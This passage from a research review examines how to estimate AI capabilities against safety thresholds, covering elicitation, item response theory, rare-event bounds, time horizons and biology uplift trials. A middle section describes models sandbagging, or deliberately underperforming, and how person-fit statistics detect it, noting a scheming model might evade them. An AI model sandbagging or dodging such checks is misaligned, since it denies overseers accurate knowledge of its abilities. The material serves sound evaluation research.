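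On this account, prompts and scaffolds are conditions, so Opus 4.6 already had the ability and the standard scaffold failed to bring it out. Fine-tuning creates a new model, but if it takes very little computation, Harding and Sharadin count its success as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They also say that a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model. For many AI agents, this leaves it unclear whether the scaffold is a condition or creates a new model.

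In Harding and Sharadin's protocol, the evaluator tests the model under several sets of conditions and concludes that it lacks the capability if it doesn't succeed reliably under any of them. This conclusion could be wrong if the evaluator missed conditions under which the model would succeed reliably.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper that first appeared in September 2025, object that most evaluators never say what they mean by capability. A test score is evidence of capability only under some theory, and different theories can give different verdicts on the same results. An average treats all questions as equally informative, while IRT does not. Other models in educational testing represent a test-taker by a list of skills. Jo and Wilson do not choose a winner. Their complaint is that all these theories came from tests of people, whose errors an analyst can reasonably treat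 as random. An AI model's errors shift systematically with the wording, the settings and the context, so they add a term for each:

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + … + random error

To estimate a model's ability when wording varies, Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of natural rewordings average out to zero. Averaging would give the wrong answer for a threshold, though it makes sense for ordinary use. If a model succeeds on 20%, 25%, 25%, 30% and 60% of tasks with five different scaffolds, the average is 32%, but a competent attacker will use the fifth scaffold. Evaluators judging a threshold therefore also have to measure effects that Jo and Wilson treat as bias.

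Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) take a third view in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, comparing a capability to fragility. A glass is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough, and an engineer measures this by varying the force. An evaluator should likewise hold the AI system fixed, vary the task features thought to cause difficulty, and record how the chance of success changes. They mention tools and deliberation time as other conditions to vary.

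Voudouris and colleagues find most current practice inadequate by this standard. A benchmark average combines different sources of difficulty, and red-teaming covers a small set of cases that someone chose for their vivid failures. They criticize IRT for inferring difficulty from patterns of success without a theory of what makes tasks difficult. ADeLe comes closer to what they want because it specifies demands in advance. (Hernández-Orallo worked on both ADeLe and this paper.) They acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features of a cybersecurity task make it hard for a language model. For tasks too dangerous to test, they propose measuring performance on harmless tasks with the same structure and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without testing it to catastrophic failure.

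*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that what counts as a capability depends on the measurement procedures and scales people choose.

Harding and Sharadin ask whether there are any conditions under which the model succeeds. That is the right question for thresholds, with two changes: it should cover only conditions an attacker could bring about, and it should count what the attacker contributes. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it, and they leave the latter for other work, but the biology thresholds depend on it. Voudouris and colleagues give better advice about how to run the tests.

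A developer has to say which configurations its claim covers, but it doesn't have to settle whether a scaffold is part of the model. Harding and Sharadin's notion of a "deployment-specific" ability helps here. A model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to do harm but cannot exercise it in that setting. A developer that offers a model only through its own interface could similarly exclude most kinds of fine-tuning from its claim. The inability argument would then depend partly on the developer's security, since anyone who stole the weights could fine-tune them freely.

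### Three ways to include the configuration

The simplest reply to the objection is to treat each configuration as a separate test-taker. Anthropic does this in its capability index, where it counts the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two models and includes only the best configuration in the trend. This approach assumes nothing about how configurations are related, but it requires a lot of testing. Three scaffolds, four limits on computation and two fine-tuned versions make 24 test-takers, and each needs results on enough informative benchmarks.

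Choosing the highest-scoring configuration also biases the ability estimate upward. If five configurations are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the highest estimate will be about 0.35 too high on average. With 20 configurations, it will be about 0.56 too high. For a single judgment, overestimating ability errs on the side of caution. But the bias can distort a trend if the developer tests more configurations of its newer models than of its older ones.

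Another option is to give elicitation its own term in the IRT formula:

P(success) = sigmoid(a(θ + e − b))

Here e is the boost from a configuration, which is the same for every model. For ten models and 24 configurations, the analyst would estimate 34 numbers instead of 240. The analyst could also predict how a model would do with a scaffold that only other models have used. To estimate the boosts, evaluators would have to run several models in the same configurations. Developers could use their own older models for this.

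The formula's weakness is that it assumes a change in configuration boosts every model equally. The experimental scaffold multiplied Opus 4.6's kernel speedup by about 2.25. If the same multiplier applied to Mythos Preview, its speedup would reach nearly 900×. That figure is unreliable, because Mythos Preview may already find without help whatever the scaffold supplied, and hardware limits how fast a kernel can run. In the Firefox test, the change that helped Sonnet 4.6 also removed the two bugs that almost every successful Mythos Preview run had relied on. An analyst can add a separate boost for each pair of model and configuration, but then the formula can't predict results for untested pairs.

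The third approach is to report ability as a function of resources. In an invented example, a model's ability is 3.0 with a limit of 1 million tokens per task, 3.4 with 10 million, and 3.8 with 100 million. If the dangerous task demands 4.5 and ability keeps rising by 0.4 for each tenfold increase in tokens, the model would need about 5.6 billion tokens to succeed half the time. At $10 per million tokens, one attempt would cost about $56,000, which would deter many amateurs but not a government. A developer could then make an inability argument for a particular kind of attacker, which a single ability estimate does not allow.

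This approach suits thresholds that already mention cost, such as Anthropic's requirement that a model replace its researchers at a competitive cost. It requires results at several budgets and reason to believe the curve will continue in the same way. Evaluators also need to know how much of the budget the model used. Jo and Wilson suggest modeling how much computation a system uses on each item separately from whether it succeeds. This could help distinguish a system that stopped early from one that used its full budget and still failed.

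None of the three methods can bound how well an untested configuration will perform. A new scaffold has no results if each configuration is treated as a separate test-taker, and its boost has not been estimated if the method uses an elicitation term. A resource curve covers larger amounts of the same resource, but a better scaffold might raise the whole curve or make it steeper, by an amount that can't be estimated from the old curve.

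A developer could still use its past underestimates to choose a margin. For example, it could record how far the ability estimate for each of 19 earlier models rose between the original evaluation and the best result anyone achieved in the following year. If the new model is like the earlier ones, there is a one in 20 chance that its rise will exceed the largest of these. Adding that largest rise to the new estimate would be better than adding an arbitrary buffer, but the result would still be a forecast, and a new method of elicitation could make the earlier rises irrelevant. Harding and Sharadin propose a complementary indicator of how hard an ability is to elicit, which is the amount of computation needed to bring it out through fine-tuning.

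### When a model holds back

All of these methods assume that the model performs as well as its configuration allows, which fails if the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. Harding and Sharadin would exclude outputs where the model was not trying. If a model refuses 80 of 100 tasks and completes 15 of the remaining 20, its success rate is 15% overall but 75% when it tries. They warn against strong conclusions when a model tries only a narrow range of tasks, since these may be the easy ones. Deliberate wrong answers are harder to spot than refusals because they can look like honest attempts. Harding and Sharadin concede that behavior alone may not show what the model was trying to do, and that researchers may have to examine its internal workings.

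Psychometricians look for signs in the pattern of answers. The largest study of this kind on safety benchmarks is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), by two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They tested 192 language models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Five test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three test whether it refuses harmless requests that look harmful, how it handles harm that depends on context in health questions, and whether it avoids repeating common falsehoods. None of the eight measures hazardous skill.

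The researchers fitted the two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark, which gave every AI model eight "ability" estimates. A high estimate means the AI model behaves in the way the benchmark rewards, usually by refusing. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 AI models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance in these estimates, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

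Refusal strictness has the clearest support. Models that scored high on two of the harmful-request benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to score low on the test of unnecessary refusals, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer could therefore raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests of every kind. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).

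The evidence for the third factor is weaker. Only two benchmarks define it, and they are the only two scored by string matching, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The statistical criteria also differed on whether there were two factors or three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion and describe the factor names as summaries, not validated constructs. This caution is consistent with the criticism of IRT by Voudouris, who is also a senior author of this study.

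The researchers used three fixed tests of 25 items, together less than 2% of the suite, to estimate the three abilities in models they had set aside. The tests' rankings of these models correlated with the full results at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89, compared with 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87 for random tests of the same length, so careful selection helped mainly with truthfulness. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated a model's full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank as tests got longer, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

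Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also measured how unstable item estimates can be. They split the models into two halves, found the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and checked those items in the other. With the usual fitting method, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding statistical priors that pull extreme values toward more typical ones raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Item estimates for a hazardous test will probably be similarly unstable if evaluators calibrate it on only a few dozen models.

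### Detecting unusual patterns of answers

Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a test-taker's answers are, given its estimated ability. For example, two models might take a test of five items with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, all with a discrimination of 1.5. If one model passes only the three easiest items and the other passes only the three hardest, both get the same ability estimate, but the first pattern is about 8,000 times as likely as the second at any ability level. In tests of people, the second pattern can indicate cheating or carelessness.

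To test the method on AI models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave them 196 harmful requests from HarmBench and, in some runs, instructed them to be as cautious as possible on all or part of the test. The auditor did not know which runs had the instruction and had no normal run of the same model for comparison. The researchers set the method to wrongly flag 10% of genuine models.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit | Typical change in estimated ability |
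|---|---|---|
| On part of the test | 90% and 97%, for two kinds of instruction | +0.24 to +0.35 |
| Throughout the test | 35% | +1.69 |

The method caught at least 80% of the selective cases for every wording of the instruction. But each wording had only 10 or 11 runs, and with eight successes in ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If 20 of 1,000 models were sandbagging selectively and the method caught 18, it would also flag 98 honest models at its 10% false-alarm rate. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely at a model, and the researchers describe the 10% rate as a choice about how many honest models to re-examine.

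The method missed most of the models that were cautious throughout, because a consistent change in behavior looks like a different level of ability. To detect it, an auditor needs an earlier estimate, made when the model was behaving normally. With such an estimate and a 40-item test, the researchers flagged 84% of these cases. The two methods together caught 94–97% of all cases, but using both also produces more false alarms than using either alone.

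These results show less about hidden dangerous abilities than the word "sandbagging" suggests. The benchmark rewards refusal, so the instruction raised the models' scores and made them look safer than they normally were. A model that sandbags on a biology test would instead look less skilled than it is. The same mathematics applies to both cases, but three conditions would be harder to meet in the second.

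The first is the earlier estimate, which a developer judging a new model doesn't have, and which would be misleading if the model had always held back. The developer could instead compare the model's score with the score its other abilities predict, and investigate if it did well in related sciences but failed easy questions about pathogens. The second is a test whose items range in difficulty, because a model that fails every item of a rule-out test leaves no pattern to analyze. The third is that honest models should fit the IRT model well. But an honest model might pass hard items it had memorized and fail easier ones that needed a skill it lacked, and a person-fit statistic would flag it just as it flags a model that held back.

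The models were also following an instruction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a scheming model might be harder to catch because it could vary its answers more adversarially. Person-fit analysis takes little enough extra work that evaluators could reasonably add it to any large test with calibrated items, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model performed as well as it could.

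In the study's third audit, the researchers correctly identified 13 of 14 models accessed through online services by comparing answers to 500 items with stored answers from the same model. One service's answers to about a third of the items on one benchmark changed within two months, whereas ordinary variation changes about 2%. A regulator could use such a check to find out whether the model a company offers still behaves like the one evaluators tested.

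### Separating ability from propensity

Sandbagging is a propensity, something a system tends to do, and it distorts estimates of capability, what the system can do. Voudouris and colleagues identify capabilities by how success varies with the demands of a task, and propensities by how behavior varies with incentives, such as signs that someone is watching.

The logistic curve does not suit propensities, because too much of a tendency can be as harmful as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives the example of choosing between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. The paper therefore gives each item an ideal band with a lower limit, L, and an upper limit, U:

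P(success) = A × sigmoid(a(θ − L)) × sigmoid(a(U − θ))

θ is now the strength of the propensity, and A scales the curve so that success is certain in the middle of the band. For the gamble, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With the paper's standard settings, a system at −1 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds about half the time, and one at 2 about 17% of the time. If the upper limit is removed, the formula becomes the ordinary IRT curve for an ability.

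The researchers built tests for four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that a lack of ability would not affect the results. They then instructed 12 models to show each propensity at one of seven levels. For most models and propensities, the measured and instructed levels had a correlation above 0.9. But a few models barely responded, including one with a correlation of only 0.12 on extraversion. This is further evidence that the same prompt can affect models differently.

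Adding propensities to ADeLe's 18 demand scales improved predictions only slightly. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable, average AUROC rose by about 0.02 when the assessor also received a rating for answering beyond one's knowledge. On six ordinary benchmarks, the gain was not significant for familiar material and was 0.019 for benchmarks missing from the training data. Changing the model's instructions had a larger effect. An assessor that used only demand levels scored 0.81 for GPT-4o when the model was told to be diffident and 0.65 when its instructions were neutral. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an assessor will remain as accurate when the system prompt changes.

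The paper predicts that propensities will matter more for agents on long tasks, but does not test this. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes replacing the scales that researchers invent for each problem with a generic set of propensities, so that the profiles of different systems can be compared.

An evaluator who suspects sandbagging could reverse the design of these experiments, keeping the difficulty fixed and varying what the model stands to gain or lose. Suppose a model passes 70% of level 3 items under ordinary conditions but 45% when the instructions imply that a high score will lead to restrictions. Difficulty can't explain the drop, and 70% is the better guide to the model's ability. If the pass rate is the same under both conditions, the evaluator has learned less, because the model may have held back both times.

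## Can ability models speak to rare and extremely hard tasks?

Even if a developer has elicited everything a model can do and the model isn't deliberately underperforming, the ability estimate will be most reliable for tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, because those results carry the most information. The tasks behind capability thresholds are usually far from that range. A task may matter even if the model rarely succeeds at it, because an attacker with hundreds of attempts may need only one success. It may also be harder than anything in the test, or take weeks and involve many steps. These three cases raise different statistical problems.

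### Small probabilities

If a model fails a task 30 times in a row, its true chance of success could still be as high as 9.5%. At that rate, 30 straight failures would happen 5% of the time, so an evaluator who wants 95% confidence can't exclude it. After n failures and no successes, the upper bound is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n, so a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many failures. Bringing it below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

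Small chances matter because attackers can try again. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 99% chance of at least one success over 500 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^500). The table shows what an evaluator could conclude about such an attacker after different numbers of failures.

| Failures in testing, with no success | Upper bound on the chance per attempt | Chance of a success in 500 attempts, at that bound |
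|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

To show that the attacker's overall chance of success is below 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker can make. Few tests of difficult tasks include nearly that many runs. METR runs each task in its time-horizon suite six to eight times, and a model that fails every run could still have a success rate as high as 39% after six runs or 31% after eight.

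The 99% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps mainly with the tasks that had mixed results.

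Models with the same average success rate can therefore pose very different risks. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a set of harmful tasks. If it has a 1% chance on every task, an attacker who makes 500 attempts at any one task will probably succeed. If it has a 10% chance on a tenth of the tasks and no chance on the rest, 500 attempts will almost certainly solve a task in the first group but never one in the second. An attacker with one particular target would usually fail in the second case, but one who would accept any target would succeed in both. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator has to run each task many times, even if that means testing fewer tasks.

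These bounds also hold only for the configuration tested. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which a new scaffold let GPT-4 Turbo exploit 71% of buffer overflows (a common type of memory error), up from 5%.

### Why good average calibration is not enough

An assessor predicts a success rate for each task from that task's features, but a low average calibration error is weak evidence that its smallest predictions are accurate enough to replace thousands of attempts. ADeLe's assessor had an average calibration error of 0.011 on familiar tasks. Another assessor could predict a 0.1% chance of success on a fifth of all items when the true rate on those items is 5%. The gap of 4.9 percentage points would add only 0.0098 to its average error (0.2 × 0.049). If its other predictions were perfect, it would score slightly better than ADeLe's while underestimating the success rate fiftyfold on the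 items that an inability argument depends on. Over 100 independent attempts at such an item, the chance of at least one success would be 99%, whereas the assessor's prediction implies 10%.

Calibration error treats the gap between 0.1% and 5% like the gap between 50% and 54.9%. Log loss, which scores a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is a better measure here because it penalizes the first gap about 30 times as heavily as the second. A developer that cites an assessor in a safety case should report log loss and, separately, the calibration of the lowest predictions.

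Predictions of very low success rates are still hard to check. Confirming a predicted rate of 0.1% requires thousands of results and nearly perfect grading. If the scoring software wrongly passes one run in 200, the evaluator can't measure a true rate of one in 1,000. For similar reasons, METR doesn't report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. It would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

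### Forecasting rare behavior

A test can provide evidence about some rare events even if they never occur in it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query leads the model to produce a particular behavior. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so researchers can sometimes calculate that a specific output has a one-in-a-billion chance without generating a billion responses.

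When a model handles a million queries, a developer has to worry about the one-in-a-million query, which a small test will probably miss. Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous that query would be from the worst queries in the test. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values tend toward one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type. They convert each query's elicitation probability to a score, take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. They extend this line to forecast the results for a larger number of queries.

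The straight line implies that the logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has halved. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10⁻², the worst of 100,000 one of 10⁻¹, and the worst of a million one of about 0.3. Evaluators who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have seen the behavior.

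Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. No other method discussed here gets as much information from a test in which the behavior never appears. Still, the method is better at undermining an inability argument than at supporting one. The forecast depends on ten data points, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. The forecast also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, while an attacker searches for queries that don't. There is also no comparable way to calculate the chance that an agent will complete a project lasting several weeks.

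### Tasks harder than any in the test

An analyst has to extend the fitted curve beyond the data to estimate a model's chance of success on a task harder than every test item. The two standard curves in psychometrics are the logistic and the normal ogive, which comes from the bell curve. When their scales are matched, the probabilities they predict never differ by more than about one percentage point, so it is hard to tell from ordinary test data which one fits better. But the ratio between those probabilities grows quickly when ability is far below the task's difficulty.

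| Shortfall in ability | Chance of success, logistic | Chance of success, normal ogive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 15% | 16% |
| 2 units | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 3 units | 0.6% | 0.14% |
| 4 units | 0.11% | 0.003% |

A model whose ability is four units below a task's difficulty would have a 42% chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts under the logistic curve, but 1.6% under the normal ogive. Whether the inability argument held would therefore depend on which curve the analyst chose.

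In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Arguing that a model can't do a task would require a more extreme figure, such as the task length at which the model succeeds only 1% of the time. Under METR's formula, that length is h × 99^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. For a 16-hour horizon, this gives about 40 weeks of full-time work if the slope is 1, and 17 years if it is 0.6. Both figures are extrapolations, since none of the tasks took a person more than 30 hours.

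The relationship between human completion time and difficulty for AI is also uncertain. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, then rose almost linearly with that logarithm. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A similar flat stretch could exist above 30 hours, but finding out would require testing tasks of that length.

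*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a problem for threshold judgments, which depend on the level a model has reached as well as on the speed of progress.

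### Harder tasks and wider intervals

Harder tests can narrow the uncertainty in ability estimates, but METR's improvement from them did not last. When METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, although only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times. Three weeks later, METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.6 with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports this interval and explains that the suite was nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours.

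METR extended its tests again in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on abilities relevant to automating AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

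Human completion times are harder to obtain for longer tasks, and open-ended tasks need human graders. When models were asked to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are evidence for an inability argument about AI research because they concern judgment, which automatically scored tests mostly leave out. The evidence is fragile, though, because it depends on a few graders and on how well the models' abilities were elicited. METR's update includes robustness checks and an index model, the MCI, in addition to the time horizon. An index can combine results from tasks that nobody has timed, but it can't measure ability beyond the hardest tasks it contains.

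Extrapolated horizons may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used ECI scores to predict the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The predictions were 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI reported for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since an entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Impossible tasks could also explain some of the gap, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the internal tasks were impossible, no model could exceed an 80% success rate at any task length.

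Even so, a developer shouldn't divide its estimates by 33, because an attacker can choose tasks that, like the tests, have clear goals and immediate feedback.

A developer can also accept the uncertainty and publish a wide interval. METR insists that readers take its intervals seriously. Its interval for Mythos Preview spans a factor of 6.5, or almost ten months of progress at the November doubling rate. An inability argument would have to hold at the upper end, 55 hours. Even that may be too low, because METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping (refitting the curve to random resamples of its tasks), and no resample contains a task longer than the longest in the suite. Publishing a wide interval can keep a developer from claiming too much. But when the interval includes the threshold, the developer can't rule the capability in or out, as happened to OpenAI with Astra in August.

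### Long tasks

Many thresholds concern whole projects, which evaluators can seldom test from beginning to end. They can test the steps separately and combine the results. Suppose a project has five steps, and a model succeeds at them 90%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 30% of the time. If the steps are independent and the model gets one attempt at each, it completes the project about 6.5% of the time:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.065

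That figure changes greatly with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each step | 6.5% |
| Three attempts at the whole project | 18% |
| A person does the hardest step | 22% |
| The same runs succeed at every step, as far as possible | 30% |
| Three attempts at each step | 53% |
| A person does the hardest step, with three attempts at each of the others | 81% |

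Retrying single steps helps far more than restarting the project, but someone has to notice that a step has failed. The failure is obvious when a program crashes, but a flawed research plan might look fine for months. The figures that include a person assume that the person always succeeds, so they fit an attacker who already has that one skill.

Correlation between steps is harder to handle. From the five separate rates alone, an evaluator can conclude only that the overall rate is between zero and 30%. It would be 30% if every run that passed the hardest step also passed the others, and zero if every run failed at least one step.

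Evaluators can remove this uncertainty by measuring each step only in runs that completed the earlier ones, because multiplying those rates gives the correct success rate for the whole task. But only about 22 runs in 100 would reach the last step, and the 30% success rate measured there would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. Starting extra runs from a correctly completed fourth step would provide more data, but it would also hide any flaws that the model's own work would have carried into the fifth.

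Some projects don't divide into steps. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. A thousand separate one-hour math problems would not count as a thousand-hour task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that AI agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with carrying out single steps. Multiplying the success rates of separately tested steps would therefore have overestimated how often those agents could complete whole tasks.

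Testing the steps is most useful when one of them is a bottleneck. A project can't succeed more often than its least likely essential step, however the steps are correlated. If an evaluator shows that a model passes an essential step at most 0.1% of the time, the same limit applies to each attempt at the project. The evaluator still needs about 3,000 failures, but they can be failures at one step instead of at a project lasting weeks. Of the replies considered here, this one best supports a claim of inability, provided the attacker can't easily retry the step, avoid it, or get someone else to do it.

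### A missing skill

A bottleneck can also expose errors in how a statistical model combines abilities. Suppose a task requires five abilities, and an AI model exceeds the demand by two levels on four of them but falls four levels short on the fifth. With a slope of 2, adding the margins gives a chance of success above 99.9%, while multiplying the separate probabilities for each ability gives 0.03%. If the fifth ability is essential, the first estimate is far too high. A single general index has the same flaw, but it is harder to see because the index has no separate term for the missing skill. An assessor based on decision trees could learn that the skill is essential, but only if its training data included failures caused by lacking that skill.

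Multiplying isn't quite right either, because a logistic curve never reaches zero, so the formula implies that a model will eventually succeed at anything. At 0.03% per attempt, 500 independent attempts would give a 14% chance of success, yet a model that lacks an essential piece of knowledge might fail all 500. Some statistical models in educational testing treat a skill as present or absent, with a small probability that a test-taker without it succeeds by luck. These models describe a missing skill better, but the evaluator then has to estimate the probability of luck, which again takes thousands of failed attempts.

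A model may also gain a skill later that it lacked during the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task could look safe and then learn what it lacks from material in its prompt. Before treating a missing skill as evidence of safety, a developer should give the model the kind of documents and examples an attacker could find, and test that skill again.

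## Do test-based abilities track real-world hazard in biology and cybersecurity?

An evaluation could measure the wrong ability even if the evaluator chooses the right curve, elicits the model's best performance, and reports an accurate uncertainty interval. For example, a model that answers virology questions better than virologists do might be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Psychometricians treat this as a problem of validity. For a capability threshold, validity has three parts: whether a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure, whether that ability is distinct from general ability, and whether the score predicts the outcome that matters.

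Benchmark builders often skip these questions. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of validity (cited in Zhu, 2026, *One Capability or Many?*).

Developers also can't show that a benchmark is a valid measure of real-world hazard by combining separate correlations. Suppose benchmark scores correlate at 0.7 with how much an AI model helps people in a trial, and help in the trial correlates at 0.7 with real-world harm. The correlation between benchmark scores and harm could still be anything from about zero to 1.

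### Does a hazard test add anything to a general score?

If scores on a biology test rise and fall only with general ability, a developer could track the general score and skip the biology test. Earlier studies, mostly of models now out of date, gave this idea some support. Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. But Burnell and colleagues (2023) needed three factors to describe 29 models, and Maimon and colleagues (2026) needed eight for 60 models. Zhu, who reviews this work, points out that the number of factors depends on the statistical rule as well as the data.

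Zhu's own study, from August 2026, uses leaderboard scores for 421 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, but its main results come from the 96 configurations with all 12 scores. Four of the benchmarks represent paid professional work or multi-step tool use, and Zhu asked whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that a general score misses. None of the 12 benchmarks tests a hazardous skill, but a developer could ask the same question about a virology test.

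Zhu found that the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. One factor accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. A second accounted for about 8%, less than the 13% that a second factor can reach in random data of the same size.

Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden benchmark. Three factors explained 81% and reduced the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero, so by this test a single score leaves out some information that helps predict performance.

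The structural and predictive tests therefore lead to different conclusions. Zhu attributes this to their different sensitivity. With 96 configurations, only a large factor stands out from noise, while even a small gain in prediction is detectable. The evidence for several abilities is still modest. The gain reversed when Zhu used tree-based methods, although those predicted less well overall. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the structure that a single score doesn't capture isn't specific to economic work.

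For a threshold judgment, the remaining prediction error matters more than the number of factors. If a hazard test behaved like these benchmarks, a developer who inferred a model's result from its general score would typically be wrong by almost half a standard deviation. If the errors were normally distributed, about one model in 30 would be off by more than a full standard deviation. Errors of this size make the general score too imprecise for judging a model close to a threshold.

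The general factor also tracks release date, which explains about half of its variation. When Zhu removed the release-date trend, the first factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the interval around that drop included zero.

Zhu recommends that benchmark builders run both tests and publish the results. A developer that did so for a virology test should hide any other virology tests at the same time. Zhu did not run this stricter version for the economic benchmarks. Even then, the developer would only be comparing scores with other scores. Zhu acknowledges that a benchmark needs an outside criterion if it measures an ability that the rest of the battery does not. Helping a person do laboratory work is such an ability, and the natural criterion is a trial with people.

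### Virology questions and written protocols

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains both kinds of evidence. Anthropic reported that the model scored 0.574 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images. Experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that as notable.

The test's format makes the gap look larger. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must identify all the correct ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). With six statements per question, someone who judged each statement correctly 78% of the time would score about 0.22, while someone who did so 91% of the time would score about 0.57.

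Anthropic also asked biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure from the published literature. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures per protocol notable.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
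|---|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

Every participant had 16 working hours. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six other people who used only the internet. The Opus 4.5 group comes from an earlier trial with its own control group of 11.

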